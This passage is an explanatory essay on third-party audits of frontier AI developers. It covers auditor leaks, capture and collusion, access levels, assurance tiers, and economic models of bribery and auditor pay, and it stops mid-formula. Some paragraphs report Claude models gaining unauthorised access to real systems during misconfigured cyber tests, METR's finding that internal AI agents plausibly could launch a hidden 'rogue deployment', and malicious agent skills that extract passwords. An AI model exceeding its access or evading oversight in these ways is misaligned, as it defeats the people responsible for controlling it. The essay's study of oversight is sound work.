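# AI audits that hold up when the auditor leaks, is captured or colludes

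## What an AI audit is and three ways an auditor can fail

An AI audit is a check on an AI company by an outside party that can see information the company does not publish. It most closely resembles financial auditing, in which an accounting firm examines a company's books and gives investors an opinion on them. AI companies have let outsiders test their models for several years, mostly voluntarily. In 2026, three US states laid the groundwork in law for third-party audits of the most capable models (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Leading AI companies also agreed that year to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Anyone who relies on such an audit has to trust the auditor to keep secrets, judge independently and report truthfully.

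Suppose an AI developer says that its new model cannot help anyone break into the control systems of a power grid. An outsider can start by asking the model for such help, but a refusal proves little, because training may have taught the model to refuse without removing the knowledge. To look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out, the outsider needs a version without the refusal training and probably also the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer's logs may show that its own staff ran the same tests and got worse results than it published. Only the staff can explain whether somebody overruled a warning before the release.

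In this example, the auditor is the outsider. A regulator is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules, and it may require the audit or act on the result. The public that relies on the report includes customers, investors, insurers and people who would suffer if the grid went down. They usually get a summary with the sensitive parts removed, and they cannot repeat the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose authors include staff of organisations that assess AI models, distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or describes a property of a model or a company. An audit does both, against a standard and with non-public information. An outside laboratory that measures how well a model attacks a simulated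 grid is doing an evaluation. That evaluation becomes part of an audit when somebody also checks that the tested model is the one customers get and that the developer followed its own release rules.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead. The public model may be safe while employees use an internal version with fewer restrictions, or the developer may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves.

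A government inspection differs from an audit in its authority. An inspector acts for the state and can have legal powers to enter premises and impose penalties. An auditor normally works under a contract with the developer, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish.

### Leak, capture and collusion

A leak occurs when secrets seen in an audit reach someone not entitled to them. The secrets may be model weights, security details or the auditor's own test questions. In the invented grid audit, a contractor on the audit team copies the prompts that got past the developer's filters to a private laptop, and a thief then sells them.

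The contractor meant no harm, and a leak does not need a bad motive. METR, a research organisation that assesses the most capable models, had two near-misses in 2026. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software send queries to a model. They used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 of credits, which a developer had supplied free of charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May attackers probed METR's public infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information either time. It was not careless by the standards of the field. In February METR (2026) had described how it used code names for developers, logged slips and restricted most logins to approved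 devices. The theft shows that auditors are targets, but it is weak evidence about how well METR guards its clients' deeper secrets, because the stolen key opened only public models.

Capture happens more slowly, as an auditor or regulator comes to serve the audited party through dependence, career ties or sympathy, without any explicit deal. Suppose the firm auditing the grid claim earns most of its income from this developer, and its lead auditor hopes to work there. The model completes two of ten intrusion tasks after small hints from the tester. The lead auditor decides that the hints disqualify both results and reports no dangerous capability. Nobody asked the auditor to do this, and a reasonable person might have made the same decision.

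An auditor can be captured if it also sells advice to the company it audits, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats this double role as a serious conflict of interest. An auditor can also be captured if the company controls it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades this control on a scale that runs from self-review, through a separate organisation paid by the company, to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms are in the middle category. Working closely with a company may also affect an auditor's independence. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, and Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raised questions about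 independence.

Collusion requires an agreement, open or tacit, between auditor and developer to report something false or hide something true. In the grid audit, the auditor writes in the draft report that the model completed four of the ten tasks unaided. The developer offers the auditor a three-year contract to remove that page, and the auditor accepts. Unlike a captured auditor, who may sincerely believe the report, a colluding auditor knows that it is false.

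The three failures harm different people. A leak hurts the developer first, but stolen weights also endanger everyone else, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Capture and collusion give the developer the report it wanted and hurt the people who rely on that report. A developer therefore has good reason to spend its own money on preventing leaks but much less reason to check whether its auditor is too friendly, so someone else has to do that checking.

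The three failures also differ in how they can be detected. Copying files can leave traces in access logs, and Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marked items in test sets so that an auditor can later find out whether a developer trained a model on them. Knowledge in people's heads leaves no such trace. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Collusion involves at least two people who know the truth, and often leaves a payment or a message, so a whistleblower can expose it. Capture may leave no document, and if it shows at all, it shows as a bias in one direction across many judgement calls. Finding that bias requires a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of a sample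 of what the auditor has already reported.

An honest but incompetent auditor can do the same damage. In tests of dangerous abilities, the pattern of mistakes probably will not distinguish this auditor from a captured one, because honest mistakes are unlikely to fall evenly on both sides. An incompetent tester can overstate what a model can do, but is more likely to miss an ability the model has, and so errs towards reassurance, as a captured auditor would. A back-check would reveal the error in both cases but not its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause, since an incompetent auditor needs better training and a captured one needs to be paid by someone else.

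Honest error in outside testing has already had consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Its staff came across that set in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found the fourth incident there.

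### What deeper access reveals and what it exposes

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what each kind allows an auditor to do.

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the model through an API and reads its outputs. This is enough for standard test sets, attacks written by hand and some automated attacks. The auditor learns how the model responds only to the inputs that were tried, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Casper and colleagues found such methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A developer that knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Charnock and colleagues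 point out that API access can still be useful if the developer adds the model's written reasoning and a version without refusal training, because the auditor can then tell whether the model is refusing a task or unable to do it.

Partial access to a model's internals, or grey-box access, may include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. An auditor can use these to estimate directly how often a rare behaviour occurs. Without them, an auditor who sends 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of never seeing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries (0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times). Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can bring out dormant abilities, as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for deeper access. The drawback of sharing the probabilities is that an auditor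 can infer the model's size and parts of its design from them.

Full access, or white-box access, gives the auditor the model's weights, its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter its output). The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures, examine what the model represents internally, and alter those representations to observe the effect. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, white-box access is the only kind that lets somebody copy the model.

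This is the central tension of AI auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) states that, resource limits aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system. The findings are hazardous too. An auditor who disproves the grid claim does so with prompts and training examples that make the model attack a grid.

Part of the conflict may be avoidable. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's programs run on the weights indirectly, typically on the developer's servers, and the auditor cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every test on the model that full access does. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious, because activations and gradients can help a determined evaluator reconstruct parts of a model and possibly its weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External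 Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list model theft, manipulation and insider threats among the dangers of remote testing. They would prefer on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time. Running tests on the developer's machines helps prevent leaks but can make deception easier, because the auditor depends on the developer to load the right model and not to watch the tests.

Weights are only part of the evidence, because they contain no record of a second, undisclosed model or of an argument before release. To learn about these, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, data, code and internal test results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws a conclusion that no test of public products could have supported. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information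 about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Time limits what an auditor can do with any of this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

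### The AI Assurance Levels

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much access and time the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit provides and which kinds of deception it could still miss.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can miss | What it asks or assumes of the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
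| AAL-1, limited | API access to several model versions; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or small team, which discloses conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | An accredited auditor with several sources of income and cooling-off periods for staff who change sides |
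| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and safety-related messages | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware | At least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies |

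Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty", and the last column matters more here. The scale mainly ranks audits by how well they would withstand a lying developer. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving anyone. Disclosure rules and cooling-off periods make a dishonest auditor less likely at these levels, but no second auditor repeats the work. At AAL-3 the proposal adds several auditors, payment from a source other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads the full reports and can inspect the audit itself.

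Whether it is enough to assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent depends on how the auditors divide the work. One honest auditor can contradict the rest if all of them examine the grid tests, but if each has a separate specialty and only one sees those tests, the honesty of the others doesn't help. Yet Brundage and colleagues mention dividing an audit into compartments as one way to protect secrets, because each auditor then has less to leak.

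In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best. For the leading companies, they recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal.

AAL-4 requires "no shared dependencies", which money and technology alone will not achieve. Two audit firms with different owners may still recruit from the same few laboratories, depend on the same clients or share software. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats a shared underlying AI model as a dependency in its own right, because systems built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If both firms use one model to read a developer's logs, they will probably both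 miss any entry that the model overlooks.

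## Economic models of bribed and captured auditors

In the invented grid audit, the developer bought a false report with a three-year contract. Economists have modelled such deals since the 1980s, mostly for factories, tax offices and polluting firms. Their models compare what an auditor would lose by lying with what the company would pay to suppress the truth, which gives a rough price for an honest audit. Whether that price applies to AI depends on assumptions that differ from model to model.

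### The three-party model

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, revised journal version 1986) laid out the model that most later work builds on. A principal wants work done properly but cannot watch it. An agent does the work and may cut corners. A supervisor sees evidence about the agent's conduct and reports to the principal. In an AI audit, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever acts on the report, usually a regulator.

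In Tirole's example, a workshop owner hires an engineer to inspect a sample of a worker's pieces and report how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the two, he can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. This fails if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, because the engineer loses nothing by reporting fewer faults and will do so for a small bribe. Tying the engineer's salary to the report does not help, because the two will agree on whichever report earns them the most in total and split the money. The owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole calls this case extreme because the owner has no other measure of quality, but an auditor on a flat fee also loses nothing by reporting fewer faults.

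To find out how much pay would keep an auditor honest, suppose that the auditor has found a violation and that reporting it would cost the developer K. The auditor earns w and forfeits it if the regulator discovers a false report, which happens with probability q. Hiding the violation therefore costs the auditor q × w on average. The developer will pay at most K for silence. No bribe can succeed if

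q × w > K.

Honest reporting must be worth more to the auditor than the largest bribe the developer would pay. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that less than this is enough to deter cheating. A developer deciding whether to break a rule for a gain of G can foresee the bribe it will have to pay, and breaking the rule is pointless if the bribe would consume the whole gain. So q × w only needs to be at least G, which is smaller than K whenever the punishment outweighs the gain.

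The gap between the two conditions matters for AI because a developer can commit a violation without intending to. It may learn only after training that its model can attack a power grid. The prospect of having to bribe an auditor could not have deterred a violation the developer did not foresee, and the developer will now pay up to K to hide the result. An auditor's pay may therefore be high enough to discourage deliberate cheating but too low to get an honest report of an unintended violation.

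The probability of discovery, q, matters just as much. If the gain from a false report is 5 and discovery is certain, the auditor must have 5 to lose. If only one false report in ten is discovered, the auditor must have 50 to lose. Ortner and Chassang have in mind settings such as pollution, where accidents, tips or random rechecks eventually expose a false report. A hidden AI ability may never be discovered, or may be discovered only through a disaster.

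The models also differ in what they assume about evidence. Hard evidence can be hidden by a supervisor but not forged. A transcript of the AI model breaking into a simulated grid comes close, if another tester can run the same inputs on the same model. With soft evidence, the supervisor can report anything, and nobody can prove the report wrong. The lead auditor's decision that small hints disqualified two successful intrusions was soft. In the 1986 version, Tirole argued that the principal cannot use a supervisor's reports if nobody can check them at all.

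An auditor can have verifiable evidence that a model is dangerous but hardly ever that it is safe, because no transcript demonstrates that a model lacks an ability. An auditor who searched well and found nothing submits the same empty report as one who found something and hid it. Regulators will therefore be tempted to pay auditors for finding dangers.

### Rewards for findings

A reward for proven violations makes the auditor harder to bribe, because the developer's bribe has to cover the reward as well as everything else the auditor would lose. Ortner and Chassang note that the reward also costs the regulator little. Developers that expect an honest report seldom cheat, so the regulator seldom has to pay it.

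Rewards also address a deal that the basic model leaves out, in which the company pays the supervisor not to look, so the supervisor never has any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal should widen the gap between pay for a report with evidence and pay for an empty one, but can ignore the problem where supervision is cheap and likely to find evidence. AI audits fit that exception poorly, because even limited ones are expensive and can miss dormant abilities.

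A large reward for reporting violations also encourages false accusations. Suppose the regulator catches half of all false reports, an auditor caught lying forfeits everything, and a clean report pays 5. A false accusation then pays better on average than a clean report once the payment for reporting a violation exceeds 10. This threshold falls as checking gets worse. Ortner and Chassang conclude that partial checking limits how large a regulator can make such rewards, and that deterrence stays expensive with fixed incentives.

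An auditor who can make a false accusation can also threaten one. In the basic model the threat is not credible, because an auditor who gets no money from an innocent company has no reason to carry it out. But Ortner and Chassang acknowledge that innocent firms often do pay bribes in practice. AI developers would be exposed to this kind of extortion, because a false report of a dangerous ability could delay a release for weeks even if a second tester later refuted it. A developer racing its competitors might pay to avoid the delay. A regulator could reduce the danger by rewarding only findings that somebody else has reproduced, but the auditor would then have no extra reason to report evidence that others can't reproduce, such as signs that staff overruled a warning.

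Governments could instead punish developers more severely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game that resembles an inspection, in which one AI model in training produces answers and another decides whether to check them. When neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the rate of checking equals the temptation to misbehave divided by the difference between reward and punishment. With a temptation of 5, harsher punishment that raises the difference from 10 to 20 cuts checking from half the time to a quarter. The rate of misbehaviour stays the same, because it depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs. The parallel with outside auditors is weaker because a contract can require them to run certain tests, but it can hardly specify how hard they must look.

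### A second auditor and divided powers

In Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée's 1993 model, the principal has two auditors. The internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor costs more and is assumed never to collude. The principal sends the external auditor at random, and the prospect of a visit keeps the internal auditor honest. In the condition above, these visits raise q. If the first auditor would lose 20 when caught and the developer gains 5 by cheating, the regulator has to repeat one audit in four, since 0.25 × 20 = 5. For audits that cost $1 million each, this adds about $250,000 per audit. A field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat included back-checks of this kind.

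This arrangement depends on the honesty of the second auditor, who in AI may well share recruits and clients with the first. If the second auditor can also be bribed, the regulator has to meet the same condition again for that auditor. AI developers also change their models often, so two honest auditors can disagree because they tested different versions, and a dishonest auditor can use this as an excuse. The developer would therefore have to preserve the exact version that the first auditor tested.

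In a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999), several regulators who each hold part of the information can be harder to corrupt than one who holds all of it. A single regulator with all the information knows what silence is worth to the firm and can negotiate accordingly, while separate regulators have to bargain without knowing what the others have learned. Some corrupt deals that would have benefited both sides therefore fall through, and the government can secure honest reports at a lower cost.

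The benefit shrinks if the regulators share what they know, which professional AI testers might do because they form a small community. Dividing an audit into compartments limits leaks, but it also means the developer needs to bribe only the one auditor who sees the grid tests, even if negotiating the bribe is awkward.

### Secretly randomised pay

Ortner and Chassang create the same uncertainty without dividing the work. The regulator varies how much each auditor stands to lose and keeps the amount secret from the developer.

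Suppose cheating gains the developer 5 and punishment costs it 10. The regulator discovers every false report, and the auditor accepts any bribe at least equal to the pay it would forfeit. If everybody knows the auditor earns 5, a cheating developer has to offer a bribe of 5, which cancels its gain and so deters cheating. If the auditor were known to earn 4, the developer could bribe it and still profit by 1.

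Now the regulator draws the auditor's pay at random, so that the chance of its being b or less is

F(b) = 5 / (10 − b), for b between 0 and 5.

Half of the auditors receive nothing, because F(0) is one half, and the others receive between 0 and 5. A cheating developer has to choose a bribe without knowing which auditor it faces.

| Bribe offered | Chance that the auditor accepts | Developer's result if the auditor accepts | Result if the auditor refuses | Average result |
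|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 62.5% | +3 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83.3% | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | does not occur | 0 |

The last column is zero for every bribe. The developer keeps 5 − b with probability F(b) and otherwise ends up with 5 − 10 = −5. The average is F(b) × (10 − b) − 5, and the formula for F makes the first term 5. The developer never profits on average from cheating, so this scheme deters it as well as known pay of 5 does.

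The best secret lottery pays auditors an average of 5 − 5 × ln 2, or about 1.53, which is the area between F and 1 over the range from 0 to 5. This saves the regulator almost 70% compared with the known wage of 5. A cruder lottery that pays half of the auditors 5 and the other half nothing also deters, at an average cost of 2.5. Harsher punishment reduces the cost of the secret scheme further. If punishment costs the developer 20, the best lottery averages about 0.68, while the known wage stays at 5.

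These savings apply only to deterrence. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability by accident faces the same lottery, and its lowest average cost is 5, whether it offers no bribe or a bribe of 5. With no bribe, half of the auditors stay silent because they lose nothing by it. With a bribe of 5, all of them do. A regulator that mainly wants to learn about accidental discoveries would get little from this design.

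Random pay can also lose its advantage over fixed pay where cheating is deliberate. A developer cannot see how strong an auditor's scruples are, so any bribe risks refusal even under fixed pay. Ortner and Chassang prove that the best policy then depends on how scruples are distributed, measured by the personal cost an auditor would bear for lying. If higher costs are steadily rarer, up to the size of the developer's punishment, random pay beats fixed pay on the same budget. If they are steadily more common over that range, fixed pay is better, because random pay makes the low-paid auditors easier to buy by more than it makes the high-paid ones harder to buy. For other distributions, they give a partial test. Random pay helps whenever the bribe a developer would choose under fixed pay is no more than half its punishment.

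Nobody has measured how scrupulous AI auditors are. Many staff at non-profit evaluators probably took the job because they were concerned about AI, which would be a reason to give them fixed pay. The opposite might be true at a commercial firm that audits AI alongside many other services.

The lottery also requires that auditors have no way to prove their pay to the developer. Low-paid auditors can get a larger bribe by posing as well-paid ones, which helps to keep pay secret. The regulator must keep to the lottery rather than give everyone the low wage, which Ortner and Chassang think is easier if it fixes the total budget first. Auditors may also find the lottery unfair and become more willing to take bribes. The calculation assumes that an auditor with no pay still turns up for work. AI evaluators can usually find well-paid jobs elsewhere, often with the developers they audit, so the pay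 in the model is best read as a premium above the next-best job. If that job is with the audited developer, an auditor dismissed for hiding evidence may lose very little.

Ortner and Chassang suggest varying the auditors' scrutiny instead of their pay, which is fairer because an honest auditor loses nothing under close scrutiny. The auditor has to know that its reports will get extra checks, and the developer must not know. A back-check that surprises both still deters bribery, but it doesn't give the auditor information that the developer lacks. Operation Ampscam in New York used hidden scrutiny: police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. AI has too few auditors for anyone to go undercover among them.

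Such a scheme is hard to evaluate, because a fall in reported violations could mean either that developers behave better or that auditors take more bribes to stay silent. Ortner and Chassang show that comparing total reports before and after a change can make the change look better or worse than it is. They propose comparing the reports of auditors who have different amounts to lose under the same scheme, then gradually shifting towards whichever mix of auditor pay would produce more reports if developers did not change their behaviour. This requires data from many pairs of auditors and companies, and there are only a handful of leading developers, so one unusual case could decide the result.

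### Capture as a payment without a deal

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A few firms each have a lot at stake and can offer politicians money and votes, while the cost to each member of the public is small. Laffont and Tirole (1991) put this idea into the three-party model, with the legislature as the principal and the regulatory agency as a supervisor that can hide what it knows about the firm in return for favours.

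These favours to the agency's staff can include future jobs in the industry, friendships with people there, and freedom from the industry's criticism. Tirole suggested in 1985 that most hidden payments take forms other than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told management little about what went on in the workshops.

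Economic models treat capture as a bribe that is worth less to the auditor than it costs the developer. A developer might spend 5 on research grants and conference invitations that are worth only 2 to the auditor, who then stays honest if honesty is worth more than 2. Bans on taking a job with a former client reduce the value that reaches the auditor, and so reduce the pay needed for an honest audit. The principal can also make decisions depend less on the auditor's report. Tirole used this idea to explain why organisations rely on impersonal rules and give middle ranks little discretion. A rule that blocks any model above a fixed test score leaves a captured auditor little room to do favours, but it also excludes judgement that regulators need when a new kind of risk appears.

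Tirole pointed out that long relationships make hidden deals easier to sustain, and saw this as one reason consulting firms exist and some civil servants move between posts. But there is a strong reason to keep AI auditors with the same developer, because auditors at the higher assurance levels need a long time to get to know its systems.

In economic models of capture, the supervisor is assumed to know the truth and choose to hide it. The lead auditor who sincerely believed that the hints spoiled two results did not choose to hide anything. A penalty might make that auditor more careful, but nobody can calculate how large it should be from the size of a bribe.

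### A market of private AI auditors

Most of these models take the auditor's skill as given. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how a government could get private AI regulators to pay for good tools and staff. The 2024 journal version replaced the private regulators with auditors.

Each auditor first chooses between high and low quality. High-quality audits cost 1 more and, in the main example, catch 60% of unsafe companies, while low-quality audits catch none. The AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to be safe always, never, or only when they face a high-quality auditor. Skipping safety work makes a company faster, and the fastest usually wins the market. The government cannot tell high-quality auditors from low-quality ones in advance, so a flat subsidy would change nothing.

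A government might pay auditors only for catching unsafe companies, a scheme that Bova and colleagues call a bounty and show to be self-defeating. Suppose a good audit costs 1 more than a poor one and the bounty is 1.2. Companies behave safely when their auditor is good, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent on quality. The auditor then cuts costs, the companies notice, and unsafe development returns. Under what the paper calls vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. A good auditor deters violations and keeps 0.2 after costs. A poor auditor encourages violations, misses them and ends up with nothing. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of quality, and it has to be larger if poor auditors catch some violations too.

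This result seems to contradict the case for rewarding findings because the two rest on different assumptions. Tirole's supervisor gets evidence without effort but can be bribed, whereas the auditors in *Both eyes open* must invest to see anything and never take bribes. Bova and colleagues discuss collusion and capture but leave modelling them to later work. An AI auditor needs expensive skills and may also take a bribe, so a sensible contract would probably combine a steady payment, which the auditor loses if it misses a violation, with a modest reward for reproducible findings. Neither model establishes how large each part should be.

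Bova and colleagues simulated populations in which auditors and companies tend to copy whoever is doing better. Vigilant incentives reduced unsafe behaviour but didn't end it, because auditors sometimes grew complacent after a quiet period. The scheme also weakens if companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does. In the model, a good auditor's expected payment is then 1.2 × 0.6² = 0.43 against costs of 1, so auditors stop investing. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard against overregulation, because in their model companies often cheat persistently where the risks are low. At the frontier of AI, companies might instead cheat persistently because the race is intense and most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Auditors would then stop investing when good audits are most needed. A payment above 2.8 would prevent this in the example, but it would cause more overregulation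 where the risks are low.

AI audits also fit the model's other assumptions poorly. The main simulations have 50 auditors and 50 companies. Bova reports that reducing the number of auditors to about 10 makes no difference, but reducing the number of AI companies to about 10 weakens the benefit, and fewer than ten developers lead the field. Companies may be unable to judge an auditor's quality before they decide how much safety work to do. The government must find violations that a professional auditor missed, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to buy. It must also control the auditor's pay. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the verification schemes that several US states have considered, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The developer could then offer future business openly in an ordinary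 contract, whereas the models assume that it has to pay in secret.

### Deposits that auditors lose

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system that makes auditors put their own money at risk. The auditors check "skills", small packages of instructions and software tools that people add to AI agents. A malicious skill can make an agent hand over passwords, for example. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe, with each vote weighted by the auditor's reputation. The system accepts the skill if 60% of the weighted vote is in favour.

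An auditor who votes with the consensus earns up to a base reward, and one who votes against it loses twice that base reward from a deposit. If a later investigation shows that an accepted skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it forfeit money. Whoever exposed the skill receives 30% of the forfeited money, the auditors who voted against the skill share 40%, and the rest goes to the system's treasury.

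Shen and colleagues conclude that honest voting is the only stable outcome of a single round. Their proof assumes that the other 19 auditors in the pool vote truthfully and that the briber offers less than the auditor would forfeit. The conclusion depends on the second assumption, because a bribe of more than three times the base reward would cover both the forfeited deposit and the lost reward. A skill developer might have no reason to pay that much, but a company whose new model is worth billions could easily afford it.

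A worse problem with the first assumption is that SIGIL initially counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the majority. Suppose that three of five equally weighted auditors sell their votes. The malicious skill passes, the three collect their rewards, and the two honest auditors each lose twice the base reward. If an investigation later overturns the verdict, each honest auditor receives 1.2 times the base reward, which does not cover the loss. Shen and colleagues concede that this payment may not be enough and add a gain in reputation. An auditor who expects the others to be corrupt or captured therefore has a financial reason to join them. If most auditors sympathized with the industry, they would do the same damage without being bribed.

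Shen and colleagues also simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors. Honest auditors started with 100 credits and finished with 189 on average. Auditors who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost all their credits, and those who lied in half of their votes finished with 35. But auditors who were right 80% of the time finished with 148. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the system tolerates honest mistakes, but it would equally tolerate an auditor who sold one vote in five. A corrupt AI auditor could risk even less by reporting truthfully for years and selling only the report that decides a major release.

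Repeated voting on skills is affordable because each check is cheap. The AI-based methods that Shen and colleagues measured used less than 3% of the monthly allowance of a $20 subscription. Five full audits of a frontier model, by contrast, would cost millions and expose its secrets to five organisations.

SIGIL addresses leaks by requiring a further deposit from auditors. An auditor proven to have leaked loses this deposit and its whole reputation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot stop an auditor from disclosing a skill after decrypting it, and that they have no reliable way to tell which of several auditors leaked it. A deposit for access to model weights would have to exceed what a rival company or a foreign government would pay for them, and few audit firms could raise that much.

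## What adding more auditors does to missed violations and to leaks

A developer that lets in five auditors instead of one shows its secrets to five organisations, but it must also silence all five to hide a violation. We can calculate the size of both effects with elementary probability, but the probabilities used here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often AI auditors leak or become captured.

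Suppose five auditors have full access to a model that breaks the rules. Each has a 0.2 chance of being captured, independently of the others, and any auditor who isn't captured finds and reports the violation. The violation goes unreported only if all five are captured, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If each auditor also has an independent 0.05 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23.

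If there is also a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one event or dependence captures all five auditors together, the chance of silence rises from 0.00032 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.10. This is roughly a 300-fold increase.

| Number of auditors | All silent, if independent | All silent, with a 10% common cause | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
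| 2 | 0.04 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.100 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.100 | 0.401 |

With the common cause, a second auditor halves the chance that no auditor reports a violation, and a third lowers it a little more. Further auditors barely reduce it and add leaks. Reducing the common cause from 10% to 5% would lower that chance to 0.058 with three auditors, which no number of extra auditors could achieve.

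Dependence has the opposite effect on leaks. If all five auditors work in one guarded room, their leaks will tend to happen together or not at all, so the chance of at least one leak is closer to what it would be with a single auditor. But auditors who work together for months may also come to hold the same opinions, so an arrangement that protects secrets can make capture more likely to spread among them.

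A regulator could not confirm a figure like 0.00032 by watching auditors at work, because it would need thousands of violations to see one that no auditor reported. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same objection to claims about software that must almost never fail. They argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. A regulator therefore has to look for causes that could make several auditors fail together.

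### What could make AI auditors fail together

If a single foundation or industry fund pays all five auditors, each of them has a reason to avoid findings that would upset it. The disclosure rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would at least reveal a shared funder. A shared talent pool is harder to avoid in a field this small, and it can give honest auditors the same blind spots. A government could also cite security grounds to order every auditor on its territory to keep a finding quiet. An auditor abroad would be out of its reach, but using one would make developers and governments worry more about leaks to another country. The developer could also cause all five auditors to miss a violation if they all rely on it to load the right model.

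The best evidence concerns the AI models that audit firms may share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges pick the better of two answers in 1,133 cases with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They estimated how many independent judges would carry the same amount of evidence with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

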